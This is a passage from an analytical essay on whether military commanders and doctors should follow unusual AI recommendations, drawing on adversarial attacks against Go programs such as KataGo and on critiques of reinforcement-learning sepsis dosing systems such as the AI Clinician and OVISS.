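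The first of three dangers they describe is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. The second is "algorithmic monoculture", in which armed forces rely on the same few models and so share blind spots. Hill and Blair propose checking a strange plan against several independently built systems, but if those systems come from the same underlying model, their agreement adds little evidence that the plan is sound. The third is that political choices become hidden in software.

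The claim that people lose skill by relying on machines is plausible, but testing it requires evidence collected over years. Experiments on how often people accept wrong advice measure their reliance on a machine at one moment, not whether their own ability declines. People can also gain skill from machines. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games got better at finding its ideas, and officers might learn the same way if they drafted their own plans before seeing the machine's.

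Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, that colleagues deliberately challenge it, and that headquarters keep methods that work without software. An army could do all this and still follow the AI's plan. The need to preserve human skill is therefore a good reason to change how armies and hospitals train people. But it is a weak reason to reject a particular recommendation, because no hospital could justify giving a patient the worse treatment to keep the doctor in practice.

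### What a doctor owes a patient

Simpson accepts that medicine may need limits that war does not, because of consent. A patient is entitled to refuse a machine's treatment because nobody can explain it, since the added risk is to her own life. A commander who rejects a better plan for the same reason puts the added risk on soldiers who have to obey. They accepted danger in general when they joined, but nobody asks for their consent to each operation. Simpson concludes that commanders must not give up better results for the sake of an explanation.

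His argument is sound when the plan is better and the military knows it. But he also says that commanders must not expose soldiers to more risk than the campaign requires. A commander who cannot find out why a plan is dangerous will struggle to show that the danger is necessary. Civilians in the area have not agreed to any risk.

In medicine, consent protects the patient's choice, not the doctor's. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a program recommends an unusual dose, that nobody can say why, and that patients who followed its advice did better in a trial. The patient may well accept, and the doctor will then have met the duty to be open without using their own judgement to make the decision. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) point out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that many patients also want to understand their illness, weigh the risks by their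 own values and have someone listen to them.

The patient with sepsis is a harder case because they may be unconscious. Relatives can sometimes speak for the patient, and some patients have written an advance care directive, but few people will have thought about whether they would accept a dose that no doctor can explain. The doctor then has to decide.

### When the doctor and the machine disagree

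Philosophers who study disagreement usually start with two equally competent people who have seen the same evidence. Some argue that each should become less confident on learning of the disagreement, others that each may reasonably remain as confident as before. Grote and Berens, whose argument Pozzi and colleagues discuss, apply the problem to a dermatologist and a program that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They suggest that deferring to the program would seem reasonable, since its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts.

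If a program has learned which doses kept patients alive and now recommends one that experts avoid, the authority of those experts gives doctors no reason to trust the recommendation. *The Deception of Certainty* treats the program contradicting the doctor, when the doctor has no way to check who is right, as a worst case and leaves open how likely it is. Such contradictions will be common with a program that often departs from ordinary practice.

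A doctor could also average their own opinion with the program's, which *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes as one form of a "peer model". Suppose only two diseases are possible. The doctor gives the first a probability of 80 per cent and the program gives it 20 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent. If tests show that the program is overconfident and that its 20 per cent should be 40, the average rises to 60 per cent and the first disease becomes the more likely diagnosis. The result depends on how well each side's confidence matches its accuracy, which doctors rarely know about the program or themselves.

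Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, object to treating a diagnostic program as a colleague. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other or find a mistake. If a program gives no reasons, the doctor must either accept a diagnosis she cannot confirm, or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a second doctor must give an opinion if the program contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. If the program confirms the diagnosis, no further step is needed.

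Kempt and Nagel designed their second-opinion rule for diagnosis, where it would catch many of the program's errors. It would work badly with unfamiliar treatments. The second doctor has had much the same training as the first and will probably find the advice just as odd, so the two would reject most strange recommendations, good or bad. The rule also doesn't help when the doctor and the program agree and are both wrong, and some patients cannot wait for another opinion.

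Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any fixed rule can settle disagreements between a doctor and a program. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, based on many similar patients. The doctor prefers to give nothing and watch closely, because she has seen that the patient is stable and been told that the patient fears bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues would have her find out whether she and the program differ over the evidence, the size of the risks or what matters most to the patient, rather than ask who has more authority. She might then settle on a short course of the drug.

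This is closer to how careful doctors work, and it uses the program's advice without automatically following it. But a compromise is not always safer than either original option. A half-dose might cause bleeding without clearing the clot, and an army that half abandons its supply line may end up both slow and short of supplies. Finding the source of a disagreement is also hardest when the program cannot show what it relied on.

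### Hunches

Those who would defer to machines reply that people act on unexplained judgements too. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any measurement shows it. Clausewitz defined *coup d'œil* as the discovery of a truth that ordinary minds see only after long study, if at all. If armies and hospitals accept such judgements from people, it seems inconsistent to reject a machine's judgements because it cannot give its reasons.

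The reply works against anyone who says that every good decision must rest on reasons someone can state. Pozzi and colleagues themselves defend doctors' trained "gut feeling", and Johnson praises commanders' intuition while admitting that it produces biases and blind spots. Both need some other ground for trusting intuition, and the obvious one is a record of being right in similar cases. A machine can have such a record too, and in medicine it may even have a better one, because few doctors count how often their hunches were wrong.

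Human hunches still have some advantages. Colleagues can ask a doctor what made her uneasy, and she can often point to something they can check, such as the colour of the patient's skin. Her hunch also affects only her own patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used program can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals. Commanders' hunches are harder to defend because few commanders fight enough campaigns to build much of a record. That is a reason to be more sceptical of military genius, but it does not make an untested machine more trustworthy.

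The reply does not weaken the arguments from purpose and consent. A general with superb intuition still has no right to choose the country's war aims, and a brilliant surgeon still needs the patient's permission to operate.

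## The case that most strange recommendations are errors

The arguments about responsibility, war aims and consent would apply even if a machine's strange advice were always right. Sceptics doubt that such advice is usually right. They accept that AlphaZero and Libratus made real discoveries, but think this was possible only because games offer conditions that war and illness lack.

### Why self-play finds good strategies

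Four conditions make self-play work. The rules of Go stay the same from one match to the next. The simulator is perfect, because a simulated game of Go is a game of Go. Both players agree on what counts as winning. And a program can easily play millions of games, and nobody is hurt when it loses. Under these conditions, a program that tries an odd move soon learns whether it loses games, so the odd moves that remain after training have passed a demanding test.

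How often a program's strange recommendations are right depends heavily on that test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program considers 1,000 unusual strategies, of which 100 are better than ordinary practice and 900 are worse. If self-play keeps 90 per cent of the good ones and 1 per cent of the bad ones, 90 good and nine bad strategies survive, and 91 per cent of the program's strange recommendations are right. If a poor simulator keeps 60 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones, 60 good and 270 bad survive, and only 18 per cent are right.

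The low figure also depends on assuming that only one unusual strategy in ten is good to begin with. Sceptics have some reason to assume this, since soldiers and doctors have had a long time to try things and keep what works. But surgeons kept radical mastectomy for far too long, so ordinary practice is sometimes easy to improve on. If half of the unusual strategies were good, 300 good and 150 bad ones would pass the same poor simulator, and two-thirds of the strange recommendations would be right.

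### What war and illness lack

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) makes the best-known version of this argument about war. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, which is useful only to people who have good data and know what they want. Armies at war often lack both. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by the quality of the data and the clarity of the goals. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but goals that are hard to specify, so people and machines should work together. Tasks with clear goals but poor data are dangerous to automate, because a weapon may efficiently attack the wrong target. Strategy and command combine poor data with difficult goals, so they should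 be left to people. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a clever enemy will change any problem a machine becomes good at solving.

Medicine also has different kinds of tasks. Some diagnoses lead directly to a standard treatment, which developers can write into software in advance. Treatment for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure depends much more on the patient's needs, so Goldfarb and Lindsay would show the machine's prediction to a doctor, who then chooses the treatment.

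In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. War fails most of them. Every war has features that earlier wars lacked, which makes old records a poor guide. Governments and officers disagree about goals and revise them, so armies tend to measure their own activity instead of its results. The task should also stay stable over time. Lindsay sees an irony here, because people expect AI to speed up war, and faster change would make AI less reliable. War comes closest to meeting the condition that users tolerate errors, though not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. The condition that excludes tasks needing long chains of reasoning and common sense is now badly out of date, because current language models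 can handle such tasks in many fields.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, argue that more data and computing power would not help. They say machine learning relies on induction, generalising from past cases, while command requires abduction, inferring the best explanation of incomplete evidence. An officer who finds an enemy trench empty, for example, must work out whether the enemy has fled or set a trap, and how often each happened in past wars may not settle it. If Hunter and Bowen are right, a machine's strange plan probably comes from applying an old pattern to a situation it doesn't fit.

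Their claim is too strong. Finding the cause of a software fault from its symptoms is also abduction, and language models now do it routinely. Brenner (2025) makes a more modest and more convincing case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*. Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, secret, corrupted or faked by an enemy's AI.

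### When the rules change

Game-playing programs run into trouble when even one of the four conditions weakens. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with fewer characters and actions. Its researchers had to adapt it by hand after the game's updates and, Scharre reports, when they gave it a new action or item, because retraining it from scratch would have taken too much time and money. Libratus played badly when its opponents found situations it had not worked out, until its developers ran extra calculations overnight. Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt the AlphaDogfight result, because the agent had become so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it.

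Engineers could repair these programs between games. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's planned missile defence system. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to make them. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. The enemy could also change its weapons on the day of battle, and nobody could test the software realistically beforehand. A longer campaign would allow repairs, but officers might not know they were needed until a plan had failed.

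### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

The most striking failures come from Go, where the rules never changed. KataGo, a freely available program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a hand-written rule to block the trick, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

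The researchers trained a new attacker against the corrected version of KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo took about 4,000 search steps before each move, enough to play much better than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

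The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but in training it discovered an unfamiliar strategy that beats a superhuman opponent almost every time. A military program that trains against a simulated enemy could make the same kind of discovery. It might produce a bold plan that wins every war game by exploiting a flaw in the simulated enemy but fails against a real one. The commander would see the plan's excellent record without seeing that it depended on the flaw.

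KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning. They typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. A long record without failures is good evidence about similar cases, but an enemy will look for different ones.

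Checking with other programs would have given false reassurance. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people beat the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai with the same attack. Separate teams built these programs, but probably on much the same design. Hill and Blair's proposal to compare independently built systems therefore works only if the systems also learned in different ways.

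### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers set a small share of its training games to start from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps per move. A third found a different way to win, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91 per cent of its games against the December version, but did less well when KataGo searched for longer.

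The researchers also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to attackers it had already faced. But a newly trained attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation, beat it in 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps and only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42 per cent of games at 65,536 steps. The researchers separately built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted ring attack.

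People can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring, yet the defended programs kept losing to new versions of it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions in which its usual moves lose.

The weakness still seems to exist in 2026. In Phoenix's *Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke says people can beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. Ke, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, made the remark on a livestream and gave no test results. In July KataGo's developers released support for transformer networks, which they describe as stronger than all earlier models. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against specially trained attackers, and the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect the new design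 alone to fix the problem.

KataGo's odd moves are still usually good in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start. *The Third Go "Man–Machine War" Begins* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) quotes him as saying that an unexpected early move in the first game made all his preparation useless. He lost that game but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (Kang, *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock*, 2026). Shin needed the head start to compete, and a student of Go would be wise to assume that there is a good reason for a strange move by KataGo.

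These defeats are more worrying for armies than for hospitals, because an enemy may steal or copy a planning program and train against it, which a disease cannot do. A medical program is more likely to fail because of gaps and distortions in patient records, as some sepsis systems did.

### Ability and feedback

In 2026, general-purpose models solved open problems in mathematics that people had worked on for decades, which is evidence that machines can be original outside games. A larger share of such models' unusual suggestions for a campaign or a treatment may also be good. In the calculation with the poor simulator, raising that share from one in ten to one in two was enough to make most strange recommendations right.

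Mathematics, however, gives feedback as exact as any game's. A model can fail a thousand times, and its users need to keep only the proof that a computer verifies. Officers cannot filter battle plans this way, because sound reasoning from a false report about the enemy's reserves still leads to a bad attack. The limit in war and medicine may therefore be the feedback rather than the machine's ability. If so, the sceptics are wrong to treat machine originality as an illusion, but right that making a model more capable does not by itself help people tell which of its strange ideas to follow.

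### Tasks that come close to a game

Some tasks in both fields meet the four conditions much better than others:

| Task | Stable rules | Accurate simulator | Agreed score | Cheap repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peacetime military supply | Mostly | Good | Mostly cost and delivery time | Yes |
| Hospital scheduling | Mostly | Good | Partly, as waiting times compete with staff workload | Yes |
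| Assigning aircraft to missions in war | Until the enemy adapts | Good for fuel and timing, poor for the enemy | Partly | Daily results, but failures cost lives |
| Drug dosing | Mostly, though patients differ | Limited | Clear for blood pressure, harder for long-term health | Many patients, but errors can harm them |
| Campaign planning | No | Poor | Disputed | No |

These ratings are rough, and war can lower them quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* (The National Interest), Goldfarb and Lindsay list logistics among the most promising military uses of AI, but point out that efficient resupply could not have made up for Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance in Ukraine. A hospital schedule is safer to experiment with, because managers can try an odd rota for a week and count the delays. Dosing falls in between, because doctors can see a drug's effect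 on blood pressure within the hour but must wait longer to learn its effect on survival.

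## Treatment and diagnosis: what the medical studies found

Sepsis is the illness for which researchers have tried hardest to find better doses with AI. In its most dangerous form, septic shock, blood pressure falls too low to supply the organs. Doctors respond with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by tightening the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs and other tissues. Nobody knows the best balance for a particular patient, and practice varies widely, so a doctor cannot dismiss an AI's recommendation just because it differs from the usual dose.

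### The AI Clinician

The best-known program of this kind is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Researchers still argue about it, partly because its developers released their code.

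The team cut each record into four-hour steps, covering up to three days around the onset of sepsis. Each step contained 48 items, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar readings, and these groups became the states. For the actions, the team divided fluid doses into five levels (none, and four ranges of increasing dose) and did the same for vasopressors, which gave 25 combinations.

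The team then estimated the effect of each combination of doses by counting how often patients who received it in a given state moved to each of the other states. If 100 patients in one state received the same doses and 40 were in a certain healthier state four hours later, the program put the probability of that change at 0.4. It ignored combinations that doctors had used fewer than five times in a state. The only rewards were +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. Starting from random choices, the program repeatedly estimated the value of its policy and improved it until no change of dose in any state raised the expected reward.

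The team then tested the policy on records of 79,073 stays at other American hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, while the program recommended them 30 per cent of the time. The team estimated the value of the program's policy at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. If one ignores the small discount for later rewards, this would mean a fall in mortality from about 22 to about 8 per cent, a large gain for an illness in which new drugs had repeatedly failed. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's.

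Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI Clinician had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. But no patient had been treated on its advice. All these figures come from calculations on old records, so the case for the system depends on whether those calculations can be trusted.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

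The team used a form of off-policy evaluation called weighted importance sampling. It gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = product over all steps of [ π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s) ]

V is the estimated value of the new policy, and Rᵢ is the reward for patient i. The weight wᵢ compares how likely the new policy was to choose that patient's treatments with how likely the doctors were to choose them. At each step, a is the dose the patient received and s is the patient's state.

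Suppose that in some state doctors choose a high dose 20 per cent of the time and a low dose 80 per cent of the time. The new policy chooses the high dose 99 per cent of the time. Three patients each spend two steps in this state:

| Patient | Doses received | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High, high | Lived (+100) | (0.99 / 0.2)² = 24.5 |
| B | High, low | Died (−100) | (0.99 / 0.2) × (0.01 / 0.8) = 0.06 |
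| C | Low, low | Died (−100) | (0.01 / 0.8)² = 0.0002 |

V = (2,450 − 6 − 0.02) / (24.5 + 0.06 + 0.0002) ≈ 99.5

Two of the three patients died, yet the new policy gets an almost perfect score because only patient A, who survived, received the treatment it recommends. This scoring is valid if the three patients were equally ill at the start, but the score is worthless if A was healthier in some way the records do not show.

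The number of patients who count also shrinks quickly as treatment goes on. If doctors agree with the policy at half of all steps, the chance that they agree at all 13 steps of an average stay is one in 8,192. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Of the 3,855 patients in the test group, on average only 25 had received every treatment the learned policy recommended. Those patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's developers kept more patients in the calculation by giving the program a 1 per cent chance of choosing some other dose, as in the table, but a few patients can still dominate the result.

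The AI Clinician's other evidence, the low mortality among patients whose doses matched its advice, has a simpler flaw. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same comparison for three policies: one that was learned, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave treatment. With all three, patients appeared to do best when their doctors came close to the policy. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients given small doses tend to do better whatever the policy is. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote this warning, which appeared a few months before their own paper.

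The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary details of how the system was built. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14 per cent. A doctor who saw one of these policies recommend a strange dose might have received quite different advice if the developers had run the same procedure again.

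### How a program learns to withhold treatment

Gottesman and colleagues also found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. No intensive care doctor would do this, but the reason for the recommendation is easy to reconstruct.

As an invented example, suppose the records contain 1,000 patients in the same very ill state. Doctors treated 990 of them, and half died. They left ten untreated, and two of those died. If survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100, treatment has an average value of 0 and no treatment has an average value of +60. A program that maximises reward will therefore recommend no treatment.

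The ten untreated patients may have been different from the rest. Perhaps their readings were briefly as bad as the others', but their doctors could see that they were recovering. Suppose that severe cases have a 50 per cent risk of death with treatment and 80 per cent without it, while mild cases have a 10 per cent risk with treatment and 20 per cent without it. Treatment then lowers the risk for both groups. But if all 990 treated patients were severe cases and all ten untreated patients were mild ones, the records would show death rates of 50 per cent with treatment and 20 per cent without it, the same figures that led the program to advise against treatment. Following that advice for all 1,000 patients would raise the expected number of deaths from 497 to 794. Statisticians call this kind of hidden difference confounding.

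Luck can produce the same mistake. If the true risk of death is 50 per cent, a group of ten patients will have two deaths or fewer about 5 per cent of the time. Across 750 states with one such rare treatment each, about 41 of the treatments would look this good by chance. A program that searches for the best result in every state will pick many of them.

A program can also overtreat because its developers gave it too few choices. Gottesman and colleagues trained one that could decide only when to put a patient on a breathing machine, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, and a breathing machine was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, it no longer used breathing machines more often than doctors did.

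### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the AI Clinician had the same faults. They noted that in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They took this as a sign that the model or the method of scoring it was flawed. They also argued that the scoring gave almost no weight to patients whom the program would have treated very differently, so it could avoid losing marks on difficult cases by departing from what doctors did.

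The developers had not yet released their code, so Jeter and colleagues built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. In one case they describe, a patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours and the program advised no treatment. They blamed the long-term reward, which did not train the program to recognize that vasopressors raise blood pressure. The original model's four-hour time steps could also hide this effect. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers on a vasopressor within the same four hours, the record may show a normal average pressure alongside the drug.

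Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small part of the data, and that one selected patient proved nothing. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest to judge it on. They said the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They defended the long-term reward because earlier trials had found that improving short-term measurements such as blood pressure or urine output can leave survival unchanged or make it worse. They wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses for patients.

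Much of this reply is fair, especially about the attempted reproduction. But if a method can give a high score to withholding all treatment from septic patients, its other high scores are hard to trust, even if the bias works differently in each case.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced stronger evidence by using the developers' own code. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), they looked for states in which the program's advice was rare and much more aggressive than usual practice. In one such state, the patients' readings were mostly normal. Doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, a choice they made about a quarter of the time. Of the patients who received this, 148 lived and 13 died. The program recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor. Only six patients had received that combination, one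 more than the minimum number the program required, and all six had lived.

The program chose the rare treatment because all six patients who received it survived, compared with 92 per cent of those who received the other treatment. But if both treatments were equally good, all six would still survive about 60 per cent of the time. One of the patients in this state was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced her drugs and fluid, and the program would have restarted them, at the risk of flooding her lungs.

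Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the program's preferred action. These states made up about a quarter of the training data. In 99 of them, the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but in 87 the program recommended one. Part of the program's preference for vasopressors may therefore come from small samples.

The model's predictions were also medically implausible. More than half of the simulated patients who went home alive were still on vasopressors, which doctors normally withdraw before a patient leaves intensive care. In the real records the figure was about 5 per cent. Every simulation of a man who had died of advanced lung cancer and pneumonia predicted that he would survive after his fluid and vasopressor doses were adjusted. Ji and colleagues found these errors by having a clinician read the patients' notes alongside the simulations,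 but a doctor at the bedside would see only the recommended dose.

### OVISS and the second drug

The most substantial study since then addressed the narrower question of when to give septic shock patients a second vasopressor. Doctors usually start these patients on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may later add another, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when blood pressure remains too low but give little help with timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

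The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The team trained the program on data from 3,608 patients in California, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. Its reward combined survival with short-term measurements such as blood pressure, which answers one of the objections to the AI Clinician. Learning whether to start one drug or wait also takes far less data than learning to choose among 25 combinations of doses.

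Among the 10,217 outside patients, the program would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would have started the drug after a median of four hours of shock instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Patients whose treatment in a given hour matched the program's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients died when treatment didn't match the advice, this ratio would correspond to a mortality of about 35 per cent when it did. This is only a rough illustration, because the actual comparison is made hour by hour.

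Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding more seriously than most earlier work did. They adjusted for many measurements of how ill each patient was and how this changed over time. They also calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden factor would have to be linked both to following the program's advice and to survival by a ratio of about 1.46, a figure called the E-value.

The records did not show where each patient's infection was or how quickly doctors treated its source, for instance by draining an abscess. An alert team might treat the source sooner and also start vasopressin sooner, and the program would then get credit for the team's other work. The researchers mention closer monitoring as a possible explanation.

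The researchers also ran two tests for effects that should not exist. The first found no link between following the program's advice and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. This is weak reassurance, because sicker patients are more likely to die in either kind of hour, so the test would probably miss the confounding that matters most. The second found no link between mortality and an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. This is better evidence that the program's timing reflected a real pattern, although that pattern could still be the behaviour of good teams.

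Other checks weakened the finding by showing that it depended on how the team set up the analysis. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour time steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or gave slightly less weight to distant outcomes.

The program recommended vasopressin for 87 to 89 per cent of patients in each outside dataset, whereas doctors gave it to a fifth of patients in one dataset and nearly half in another. If hospitals that use vasopressin readily are better in other respects, some of the apparent benefit is due to those other differences. When the team allowed for differences between hospitals and wards in the largest outside dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which now included the possibility of no benefit.

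Such a program can also be difficult to move to a new hospital, because it can only recommend a sensible dose if it has a record of what the patient is already receiving. The AI Clinician's developers had to exclude 331 of the 459 intensive care units in their test database because the dose records were too incomplete, and Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions.

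OVISS is a good reason to test giving vasopressin earlier, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the program at the bedside. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by clinicians, notes that previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in clinical settings and then expand it nationally. If they don't randomly assign patients when they do this, the new records will have the same weakness as the existing ones.

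### What has reached the bedside

By December 2026, no published randomised trial seems to have tested whether following a learned policy for fluids or vasopressors saves patients with sepsis. A review from May, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI and fluids as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

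The AI Clinician has come closer to use with patients than most such systems. Its developers first ran it in shadow mode, where its advice could not affect anyone's care, and showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors. The next study, XP2, was to run the program in real time on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. It was not designed to show whether the program saves lives. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants and describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial.

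XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. Another copy of the registration, also headed *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown and shows no update since February 2023. Neither its results nor the randomised trial it was meant to prepare for appears to have been published. In 2024 members of the team published a small study of how doctors respond to the system, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues' *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*. Doctors' acceptance of the system does not show whether it improves patients' survival.

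Other recent studies of AI in sepsis also did not test whether unfamiliar treatments work better. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised trial, used AI to tell emergency doctors how well they had followed the standard treatment rules. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) judged doctors' choices against experts' scores, which cannot show that a treatment most experts would reject is better than the one they would choose.

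Ordinary trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. In ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors, or more fluid and later vasopressors. The trial took place in 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. The main result, reported in St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, was that patients in both groups spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital.

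This makes the AI Clinician's predicted gain look even less likely, but it does not test the program itself. The program was meant to choose different doses for different patients, and a trial's average result can hide large differences between them. If early vasopressors reduced the risk of death by five percentage points in half of patients and raised it by five in the other half, a trial would find no effect overall, but a program that could tell the two halves apart would still save lives. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review from September 2026, suggests that some patients may benefit, especially those whose blood vessels have relaxed the most. It attributes the conflicting results of records-based studies mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and how researchers defined early treatment.

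### Diagnosis has an answer to check

Diagnosis is easier to test because doctors often find out which disease a patient has. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

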